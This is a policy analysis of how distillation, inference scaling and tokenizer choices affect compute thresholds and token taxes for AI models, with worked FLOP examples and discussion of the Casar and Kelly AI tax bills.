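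Students also sometimes outperform their teachers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used them to teach models of various sizes. Every student that was larger than its teacher outperformed it. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with a half-billion-parameter teacher that could have scored at most about 41%. With a teacher of its own size, it reached 87.3%, about what direct reinforcement learning would have achieved. The test covered the same kinds of maths that the teachers had trained on, so the results are not evidence about unfamiliar tasks. They do show that a rule covering only the students of very large teachers would miss some useful distillation.

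None of these experiments tests the abilities that regulators worry about most, such as breaking into computer systems. These abilities involve long, multi-step tasks, and Epoch AI expects developers to need large-scale reinforcement learning, on top of any distillation, to produce them.

### Three ways to count one student

The teacher from the previous section has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well above the EU's threshold. If its developer trains a student with 17 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, that training takes about 10^24 FLOP. A rule could count only the student's training, or it could add the computation that the teacher used to produce the training data. It could also add both that computation and a share of the teacher's own training, which the table sets at one tenth.

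| What the teacher provides | Student's training only | Plus producing the data | Plus a tenth of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of worked solutions | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.004 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 trillion tokens of text | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Probabilities for all 10 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

A rule that also counted the computation used to generate the data would catch distillation mainly where it helps least. Running the teacher over all 10 trillion tokens takes ten times as much computation as training the student and pushes the total over 10^25 FLOP. Generating 4 billion tokens of worked solutions adds only 0.4% to the student's training computation. In the experiments, using the teacher's probabilities in pre-training saved a modest amount of computation, while training on worked solutions saved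 a large amount.

Adding a share of the teacher's training compute to each student's total raises every total, but someone has to choose the share. Suppose the developer distils 20 students. If each student's total includes a tenth of the teacher's compute, the 20 totals together include 10^26 FLOP of it, twice what the teacher's training took. If each includes all of it, they include 10^27 FLOP, because the same run is counted 20 times. A tax on compute could hardly work this way, since the developer would be taxed 20 times for one run. Repeated counting is less of a problem for a threshold, because a threshold applies to one model at a time and all 20 students may have learned from the teacher.

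Splitting the teacher's training compute equally among its students avoids the double counting, but a developer can game this rule by distilling more students. With five students, each is assigned 10^25 FLOP from the teacher and has a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer distils a sixth student, every total drops to about 9.3 × 10^24 and all six fall below the threshold, although the first five have not changed.

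Teacher compute also poorly predicts how much the student gains. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through how well the teacher predicts text, and that beyond some point a better teacher produces a worse student. Multiplying the student's own compute by the estimated saving would fit the evidence better. If the factor were five, this student would count as 5 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold, while one trained with 3 × 10^24 would count as 1.5 × 10^25 and cross it. But the factor might be 1.5 for one method and far more for another, and no experiment has measured it near the threshold.

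The number of students needed to offset the compute used to train the teacher depends on how much distillation saves. If it cuts a student's training compute by a factor of five, each student saves 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and 13 students offset the teacher's training. At a factor of 1.5, it takes 100 students.

Many 2026 models were distilled from teachers no larger than themselves. Hugging Face describes developers such as DeepSeek and NVIDIA training separate specialists in subjects like maths and coding, then distilling them into one model. For example, a base model might take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and each of ten specialists another 5 × 10^23. If the developer averages the specialists' weights, the EU's rule on combined weights gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25. If it distils them into a fresh copy of the base using another 5 × 10^23, and the specialists' training isn't counted, the total is about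 6.5 × 10^24 plus the compute used to run the specialists. Developers chose this method because it works well, but the gap between the two totals is unrelated to what the finished model can do.

### Secret teachers and other companies' models

Any rule that counts compute beyond the student's own training requires information about the teacher. If the developer never released the teacher, only the developer has that information, and a regulator would have to find the teacher in the developer's internal records. Sometimes the teacher is also unfinished. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still in training, so there was no final total of the teacher's compute to divide among the students while they trained.

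If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer knows how many tokens it bought but usually not the teacher's size or training compute. Outsiders can only guess at these, and Epoch AI calls its own figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's o1 a "speculative guesstimate". A developer could therefore honestly report a share of the teacher's training compute that is several times too high or too low.

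The hardest case is distillation without the consent of the teacher's owner. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models. It objects to the companies breaking its terms of service, and it thinks the teacher's safeguards are unlikely to survive in the student. Losing those safeguards would be a particular problem for oversight if the student's compute count also kept it below the threshold for safety testing.

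Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, but they aren't the only source. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. China's commerce ministry has accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

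In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. A FLOP count of the student's training alone likewise leaves out the compute used to generate that data. Some of the advisory's details need care, however. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, whose original versions came out months before either teacher.

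A company that obtained its data this way is unlikely to declare it, and declaring it would hardly change the count. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges, may have collected 100 billion tokens. Generating that much text with the 500-billion-parameter teacher in the example would take 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU's threshold.

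## Scaling measurements: shifting compute from training to use

Distillation requires a good teacher model, but a developer may get better answers from a finished model just by running it for longer. This extra computation happens after training, so it doesn't count toward any of the thresholds now in force. How much this weakens the thresholds depends on how much capability the extra computation adds, and on which tasks.

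### How a model gains from more computation

The simplest method is to let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token builds on the ones before it, so the model can break a hard problem into easier ones, notice a mistake and go back. The gains have limits, partly because models handle very long texts less reliably.

Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calls this the most common method. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

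Making many attempts only helps if someone can tell which one succeeded. For a computer program with automatic tests, or a mathematical proof in a formal language, a machine can reject the failures. For most other questions, the developer has to use something weaker, such as a vote among the attempts. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows that accuracy therefore levels off at 50% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. With a perfect checker, it would approach 100%.

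A second model can also score the attempts. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified version of this setup and finds that extra attempts help more than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Developers can also run several copies of a model as a team. One copy might divide up a job, others might work on the parts, and another might check the results. Together they can handle more material than one copy can read at once, but they use some of their computation to read each other's work.

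### Measured exchange rates

The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which covers several techniques but was published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. In one experiment, researchers trained players of the board game Hex in different sizes and varied how many future positions each could search. For weaker players, about 40 times more computation per move made up for a tenfold cut in training. AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, needed about 30 times more computation in use to make up for the same cut.

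*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a similar range but takes it from Epoch AI's work, so it is not an independent measurement. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses newer data from public test results for models grouped by training compute.

| Source and kind of task | Increase in inference per task | Training compute it replaces |
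|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10 to 100 times | 10 times |
| Epoch AI: step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier ones | 100 to 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Epoch AI: code and formal proofs, with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord: general rule of thumb | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla: graduate-level science questions | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |

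In the last row, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in operations is probably smaller, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use fewer operations per token. If they have about a third as many parameters, as standard scaling rules imply, they need only about 4.5 times as many operations.

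Extra inference may therefore be a better substitute for training than the post concludes, at least on this test. But the comparison is rough, because the groups mix models released at different times and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates.

Other results in the same post suggest that the substitution works less well on hard tasks. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. As the models used more tokens, the larger one's score rose five times as fast as the smaller one's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. When the larger model gains more from extra tokens, a developer can't easily make up for a smaller training run by using more tokens.

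In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores also levelled off as models used more tokens, although newer models could generally use more tokens before this happened. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* likewise says that compute can be shifted from training to use only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. However, Ruiloba Portilla's data do not cover repeated attempts with selection, which produced the largest exchange rates in the table.

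That method suits some dangerous tasks. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program can check each attempt privately and easily. Checking an attempt at designing a pathogen is much harder because it requires laboratory work.

### One task, a million tasks and the training run

The model from the first section has 100 billion active parameters and took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The table shows the effect of more attempts at each task.

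| Attempts per task | FLOP for one task | FLOP for a million tasks | Tasks that match the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^21 | 4.5 billion |
| 100 | 2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^23 | 45 million |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^25 | 450,000 |

A team of 20 agents that write 50,000 tokens each would use as much compute as 100 attempts at one task. Even 10,000 attempts take about 1/450,000 of the compute used in training.

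The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and its training count remains 9 × 10^24 operations. By Epoch AI's estimate for most language tasks, a developer that halved its planned training run to stay within the EU's threshold could recover the lost performance by using two to four times as many operations per task. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length, so they might have used some of that extra inference anyway. As with distillation, only the inference beyond what they would have used anyway makes up for the cut.

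*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that extra inference, unlike training, improves only the current answer. But a user can save the extra compute for hard or valuable questions, and developers can make the improvement permanent by training on the better answers. For example, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used a long search to choose its moves, trained its network to predict those moves without the search, and repeated the process. A developer that trained a language model this way in Europe would have to count the search toward the model's training compute if it kept the resulting data private.

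### What an inference threshold could count

A legislature could respond by setting a threshold for inference too. It would first have to choose what to add up.

| Unit | What the total would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Computation behind one reply | A user can spread one job over many requests |
| Task | Effort spent on one problem | Often only the user knows which requests belong together |
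| Customer | All work for one person or company | One user can open several accounts, and a large employer may have thousands of ordinary users |
| Model | All use of the model since release | The total rises with popularity |
| Data centre | All work at one site | The site serves unrelated users, and they can move work elsewhere |

A task is the unit closest to what regulators worry about, because capability depends on how much computation goes into a single problem. It is also the hardest unit to observe, because a user could send 10,000 separate requests for one task and choose the best reply on their own computer, and the provider would see only ordinary requests.

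A total for each model is much easier to collect, but ordinary use by enough people would push it past 10^25 FLOP without making the model any more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes the related objection that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how people used those objects.

Counting at data centres would require the authority to learn what customers were doing, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers more intrusive than looking for large training runs. The authority would also need a way to separate training from use. Software can currently tell them apart by their patterns of computation, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns may converge. Reinforcement learning already combines the two, because the model generates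 attempts and then learns from them. In one run that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, generating attempts took about four times as much compute as the training itself.

Ordinary engineering changes the totals as well, and it affects tokens, operations and chip time differently:

- Caching stores the results of reading a text so that the model needn't read it again. If a user asks ten questions about a 100,000-token document, the example model uses 2 × 10^17 FLOP to read it ten times, or 2 × 10^16 to read it once. The user has still sent a million tokens.
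- Batching runs many users' requests together. It barely changes the number of operations, but it lets the chips waste less time waiting for data, so an estimate from chip-hours would be lower.
- A small helper model can draft text for a large one to check. The large model still processes the drafted tokens it rejects, so operations can rise even though the answer is no longer. If a 10-billion-parameter helper instead writes 80% of the tokens itself, total operations fall by 72%.

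These are mostly honest ways to save time or money. Most of the savings would not change a token count, but they would make it easier to stay under a threshold in operations, whether or not the system became less capable.

The work of using a model is easier to split up than the work of training one, because separate attempts at a problem can run independently until someone compares the results. A user could divide 10,000 attempts among 20 accounts or several providers and lose almost nothing. A per-customer limit would therefore work only if providers verified identities and shared records.

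### The 2026 feasibility taxonomy

Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference, using product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and a less detailed survey of Amazon's. Commercial products already support 15 of them.

| Purpose | In production now | Not yet in production |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 of 6, including token counts per request and customer identification | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; measuring energy per request |
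| Verification | 4 of 7, including signed records of an agent's tool calls | Secure hardware that certifies which model ran; two kinds of proof or certificate for each output |
| Enforcement | 7 of 7, including rate limits, output filters and suspension | None |

"In production" here means only that at least one major provider sells the underlying feature, not that a regulator could rely on it. Providers already count tokens for billing, for instance, and list reasoning and cached tokens separately. But a rule based on operations would also need to count the computation done by any helper model. Ansari considered including a way to account for helper models that draft text, but dropped it because no provider offered one.

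The taxonomy also rates 13 of its 20 methods as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against one with a state's resources. It rates none as adequate against a state that runs models on its own hardware, since most of the methods depend on a cooperative provider. Providers also can't see what people do with downloadable models on their own computers. The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

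Ansari adds that monitoring either training or inference alone gives comparable coverage only while developers have limited ability to substitute one for the other. The exchange rates above suggest that they can already do so to a considerable extent for some tasks. Monitoring inference also raises a privacy problem that training thresholds mostly avoid, because tracking individual requests is more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting.

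### Combining training and inference in one measure

The most obvious combined measure adds a model's training compute to all its inference compute. This sum could serve as the base of a tax on computation. But if it were used for a safety threshold, it would rank a weak but popular chatbot above a powerful model that its developer uses only internally.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest adding logarithms instead, so that each tenfold increase counts the same however large the total already is:

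score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

They call this measure imperfect and don't propose values for a and b. Under Ord's rule of thumb, a would be 1 and b would be 0.7, so a hundredfold increase in inference per task would count as much as a 25-fold increase in training. With 100 attempts per task, the example model would score the same as a model trained with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP that makes one attempt.

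That might be about right for programming with automatic tests, but it would be wrong for recalling an obscure fact, because retrying cannot supply missing knowledge. The formula also has no plateau. Ord uses the same rule to suggest that 10,000 times more inference could raise a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 one. Ruiloba Portilla doubts this because scores level off. The measure also has the same problem of units, since a user who splits one large request into 100 small ones lowers the inference term without changing the work.

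Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting only inference compute above a normal baseline, which they set in their example at about 10^11 FLOP per request for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with that much compute and the usual ratio of data to parameters has about 90 billion parameters, so it needs more than 10^11 FLOP to generate a single token. An answer of 5,500 tokens would take about 10^15 FLOP, which they treat in the example as equivalent to raising the training total to 10^26. Almost any model that reasons before answering would therefore cross the EU's threshold. The baseline needs to be much higher, and to stay realistic it would have to rise as longer answers became normal.

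As an alternative, Ord suggests keeping the main training threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given extra training to make use of long inference. This avoids metering users. But most leading models have now had that training, so in practice the second threshold would replace the first.

### Cost and records

Gaming a training threshold by shifting compute to inference takes a lot of compute for a popular product, because every answer uses more of it. Suppose a developer saves 10^25 FLOP by halving its training run, then triples the computation per answer. If the model would otherwise have used 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token to process 45 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the extra inference takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice what the developer saved. The same chips could serve only a third as many users.

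Companies with many customers have a reason to shift compute from use to training, which raises their training counts. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold without hurting performance, because a smaller model can make up for its size by learning from more text.

Large-scale use is also hard to hide. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 11 hours to make 10,000 attempts at a task. A million such tasks would take 11 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the original training run, and cloud providers would have records of that use. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the tasks would cost $22 million. The true cost would probably be higher, since chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than in training.

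These costs are much less of a barrier to someone who needs only a few answers. A thousand tasks with 10,000 attempts each would cost about $22,000 and use 0.2% as much compute as training the model. A cloud provider could easily overlook that much use among its ordinary customers. Ord raises the same concern about people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, who could get good enough answers from a wider range of models if they spent more on each answer. Prices are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of standard tests fell by a factor of about 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously with the method.

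The low cost of a few intensive tasks also helps evaluators. Epoch AI suggests that they use heavy inference to find out what a model could do before such use becomes widely affordable. Running 1,000 test problems with 10,000 attempts each would cost an evaluator the same $22,000. The European Commission could use the results when it decides whether to designate a model that falls below its threshold.

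## Tokenizer comparisons: how the count changes for the same text

A 10,000-character document is 2,500 tokens if a model's tokenizer averages four characters per token, and 2,000 if it averages five. Developers choose their own tokenizers, so a law that taxes or limits tokens lets the companies it covers set the size of the unit. Ordinary tokenizer changes have already changed the count for some texts by a third or more.

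### How a tokenizer works

Most language models use some version of byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. It first splits a large sample of text into single characters, or into bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, merges the pair into one new symbol wherever it appears, and repeats the process.

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has 22 characters, including spaces. The most frequent pair is "a" followed by "t", which occurs three times, so merging it leaves 19 symbols. Several pairs now tie with two occurrences each. If the program picks the earliest, it merges "t" and "h", leaving 17 symbols, and then "th" and "e", leaving 15. The tokenizer's vocabulary, its list of possible symbols, now includes "at", "th" and "the". The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to new text,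 so "that" becomes two tokens, while "dog" stays as three.

Commercial tokenizers repeat this step tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Every merge shortens the sample, so a larger vocabulary usually means a lower count, although later merges save less because the most frequent pairs are merged first. A larger vocabulary also makes the model slightly larger, since the model must assign a probability to every entry. If a model with 100 billion parameters represents each token by 10,000 numbers, expanding its vocabulary from 100,000 to 200,000 entries adds about a billion parameters to its final layer, or 1% of the model's total.

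The number of tokens in a text follows from the average length of a token:

tokens = characters / average characters per token

Raising the average number of characters per token from 4 to 5 cuts the token count for the same text by 20%. Meta made a similar change between two generations of its models. According to its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta replaced a vocabulary of 32,000 entries with one of 128,000, and the average on a sample of English rose from 3.17 characters per token to 3.94. This reduced the token count for that sample by 19.5%.

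Most tokenizers don't merge text across spaces, which keeps tokens from growing much longer than a word. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase et al., 2025) removed this limit, so that a phrase such as "by the way" could be a single token. With the same vocabulary size, its tokenizer produced up to 33% fewer tokens than an ordinary one. An 8-billion-parameter model that used it scored an average of four percentage points higher on 30 tests than one with an ordinary tokenizer and the same training compute. A developer could therefore cut its token count by up to a third without making its model worse.

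### The same message in different languages

A tokenizer shortens text less when the text is unlike the sample it was trained on. If the sample is mostly English, few of the merges will apply to Gujarati, so a Gujarati word will be split into many tokens.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) compared token counts for translations of the same sentences. Some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others. Even for models that read single characters or bytes, the length of the same text differed more than fourfold between some languages. One reason is that the usual encoding stores an English letter in one byte and a Gujarati or Chinese character in three.

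Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap between languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The Gujarati version fell from 145 tokens to 33, and the English one from 27 to 24. Under a flat tax per token, the tax on the Gujarati greeting would have been 5.4 times the tax on the English one with the old tokenizer, and 1.4 times with the new one. A regulator that tracked token use in Gujarati would have seen a 77% fall for the same greeting.

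### A tokenizer change at Anthropic

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, moved in the other direction, toward higher token counts. Anthropic said that the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text, but that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. At the top of that range, text that had averaged four characters per token would average just under three. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) describes a tool for running the same text through several models and says that Opus 4.7 appears to be the first Claude model to change tokenizers.

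Some outside measurements were higher than Anthropic's range. The investor Tunguz quotes Willison's figure of 1.46 for one text. AI Beat (2026) reports another tester's results: 1.47 for technical documentation, 1.29 to 1.45 for code, about 1.20 for English prose, and hardly any change for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These tests are informal, and the exact ratios may not hold for other texts, but the tests are easy to repeat because Anthropic offers a token-counting service.

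The price per token stayed the same, so customers paid more for the same text. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville studied customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. Costs rose 12% to 27% for those who moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except on short prompts. That increase reflects both the new tokenizer and changes in how much the model writes. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 reasons for longer at high effort settings, but that overall token use improved on an internal coding test. A model can therefore use fewer tokens to finish a job even when its tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text.

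According to Tunguz, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool, acknowledged that the company had raised customers' usage limits to make up for the extra tokens. Anthropic could do this as soon as it changed the tokenizer, but a legislature that had written a token limit into a statute would first need to learn of the change and then amend the statute.

The case shows that a company's token totals from before and after a new release may not be comparable. The change was not an attempt to avoid a token tax, because none was in force. A tax per token would reward the opposite change, towards longer tokens.

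### Bytes, images and sound

Some models have no fixed vocabulary. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni et al., 2024) describes a model from Meta that reads bytes and groups them into patches, which are longer where the text is easy to predict. Most of the computation happens once per patch. A page of 4,000 English characters is 4,000 bytes, but about 670 patches if they average six bytes each. A rule written for tokens could apply to the bytes, the patches, or neither.

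Models that handle pictures usually cut them into small squares and treat each square much like a token. A picture 1,024 pixels on each side is cut into 4,096 squares if each is 16 pixels wide, but 1,024 if each is 32 pixels wide. The developer chooses the width and may also shrink the picture first.

For sound, the developer chooses how many tokens represent each second. A minute of speech might contain 150 words, or about 200 text tokens. A model that splits sound into 25 tokens a second would use 1,500 for the same minute, over seven times as many as for the transcript. A combined total of text, image and sound tokens therefore depends heavily on these choices.

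### Fewer tokens in training

A token tax applies to the token count itself, so a tokenizer that produces 20% fewer tokens for the same text cuts a flat tax by 20%. The model normally does less computation too, but the tax would fall just as much if the developer left the model unchanged and billed customers in larger units.

A training threshold is set in operations, so a developer can't get under it just by relabelling the text. Suppose a developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 72 trillion characters. At four characters per token, that is 18 trillion tokens, and training takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. At five characters per token, it is 14.4 trillion tokens and 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. The text is the same, but the chips do a fifth less work, so an inspector who checked chip-hours or electricity bills would find them lower too.

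Whether this counts as gaming depends on how capable the model is. The *SuperBPE* results suggest that longer tokens need not make a model weaker, at least at 8 billion parameters. However, longer tokens give a model fewer steps to process the same text. Anthropic accepted a higher token count in return for better processing, so reducing the count beyond some point may make a model less capable. A developer that trained on the same 72 trillion characters with 1.35 times as many tokens would need 1.46 × 10^25 FLOP.

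As with other efficiency gains, a regulator would struggle to prove why the developer changed the tokenizer. The possible reduction is also limited. Raising the average from four characters per token to five cuts the token count by 20%, but a second 20% cut requires an average of 6.25.

The size of the training data, which the Commission can weigh when it designates a model, is more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. The same text would come to 18 trillion tokens with one tokenizer and 14.4 trillion with another.

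### The Casar bill: tokens converted into dollars

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in the House with two other Democrats in August 2026, and a third has since joined them. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), gives the bill's purpose as taxing "artificial intelligence token usage" and setting up a Work Protection Administration. The agency would fund jobs in fields such as construction and child care.

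Companies would work out two amounts and pay the larger. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* summarises them as:

- the fair market value of the tokens processed × 2%
- payments for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies × 3%

These are the starting rates, which apply while a broad measure of unemployment is at or below 5%. Both rise with unemployment, as *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports.

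The first amount is a percentage of the tokens' value, so a new tokenizer often wouldn't change it. Suppose a company sells a million tokens for $10, then adopts a tokenizer that encodes the same text in 800,000. If it raises its price to $12.50 per million, customers still pay $10, and a 2% tax on value is still 20 cents. A flat tax of $1 per million tokens would fall from $1 to 80 cents.

Tom Steyer proposed a flat per-unit tax as a candidate for governor of California. Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes it as "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data processed, without specifying the fraction. Falling prices make a flat tax more tempting to game. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but if competition drives the price down to 50 cents, the tax is twice the price.

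Under the Casar bill, a company that sells all its tokens at market prices would pay 3% of its revenue, because that is more than 2% of the tokens' value. The token calculation applies only when the tokens' value exceeds 1.5 times the payments, which means the company gives away, discounts or uses internally more than a third of the total value. The calculation therefore serves mainly as a backstop for AI services with no visible price.

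Somebody has to estimate a price for tokens that aren't sold, so the tokenizer can matter again. Suppose a company runs 100 trillion tokens through a model it never sells, and the tax authority values them at $5 per million, the price of a rival's model. The tokens are then worth $500 million, and the tax is $10 million. If the company switches to a tokenizer that uses 80 trillion tokens for the same text, the tax drops to $8 million, unless the authority adjusts the price for the size of the token.

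Summaries of the bill also differ on which tokens count. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to the tokens companies sell, while PolicyRisk refers to tokens processed. If only sold tokens count, the backstop doesn't cover internal use. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill defines tokens broadly, as discrete units of data. That definition probably covers bytes and image patches as well as pieces of words, but it doesn't set a common size for them.

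Models with downloadable weights get a separate rule. According to Casar's office, the company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. The tax then depends on the company's reason for using the model, which is harder to check than any of the counts. A company could describe the same software as a way to improve service rather than save on staff.

### The Kelly bill: 10 kilobytes as a unit

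Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. It would put three new taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). One would apply to digital advertising revenue, another to AI firms' "excess profits", and the third to AI use, measured by the data generated. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

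The tax commentator Leahey (2026) points out that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Ten kilobytes of plain English text is about 10,000 characters, which is 2,500 tokens with one tokenizer and 2,000 with another, but one unit under the bill either way. So a developer couldn't lower the count by changing its tokenizer, and an auditor could measure a stored answer without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

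A byte count still depends on the file format. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 3.1 million bytes, or 315 units. Compressed, the same picture might take 300,000 bytes, or 30 units. Compression also shrinks text, so the tax rules would have to say whether to measure data before or after compression. They would also have to set a standard text encoding, because a Chinese character takes three bytes in the usual encoding and two in another common one.

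Counting bytes also makes a picture look like far more work than a text. The 30 units for one compressed picture equal 300,000 characters of English, about the length of a short novel. A company that generates video could owe far more than one whose model writes legal briefs, although the briefs may replace more paid work.

Rounding could also matter. Twenty answers of 500 bytes each count as 20 units if the company rounds each answer up to a whole unit, but as one unit if it adds up the answers before rounding.

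The largest gap is between how much data a model outputs and how much processing that output takes. By the formula in the first section, writing 2,500 tokens, which produces one unit, takes 5 × 10^12 FLOP with a 1-billion-parameter model and 2.5 × 10^15 with a 500-billion-parameter one. A model could also reason for 10,000 tokens and then answer "yes", which is three bytes. If the tax counts only the data that reaches the customer, that reasoning is untaxed.

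### Tokens, bytes, price and operations compared

The table shows one job measured in all four units. In the first row, a 100-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 characters of English at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Each later row changes one thing from the first. The Gujarati row assumes a translation of about the same length and uses the token ratio from the 2024 greeting. The byte column counts only the finished answer.

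| Job | Tokens | Bytes | Price | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answer, 4 characters per token | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2.5 cents | 5 × 10^14 |
| Tokenizer averages 5 characters; seller keeps the total price | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 cents | 4 × 10^14 |
| Answer in Gujarati | 3,400 | about 25,000 | 3.4 cents | 7 × 10^14 |
| Model a tenth the size, at a fifth of the price | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.5 cents | 5 × 10^13 |
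| 10,000 tokens of reasoning before the answer | 12,500 | 10,000 | 12.5 cents | 2.5 × 10^15 |

A token count includes the extra reasoning if the company reports it, but it doesn't reflect the size of the model, and it changes with the tokenizer. A byte count doesn't change with the tokenizer, but it leaves out both the reasoning and the model's size. An operation count reflects all of these changes, so it is the best of the four measures of computation. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, because customers can't see the parameters or the chips.

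Price works best for a tax, since companies already keep accounts of their sales. It is harder to apply when AI has no separate price. If an office-software company includes an AI assistant in its subscription, or a search company funds one with advertising, somebody has to decide how much of the revenue to attribute to AI. Price would also make a poor safety threshold, because a capable model becomes cheaper to use every year without becoming less dangerous.

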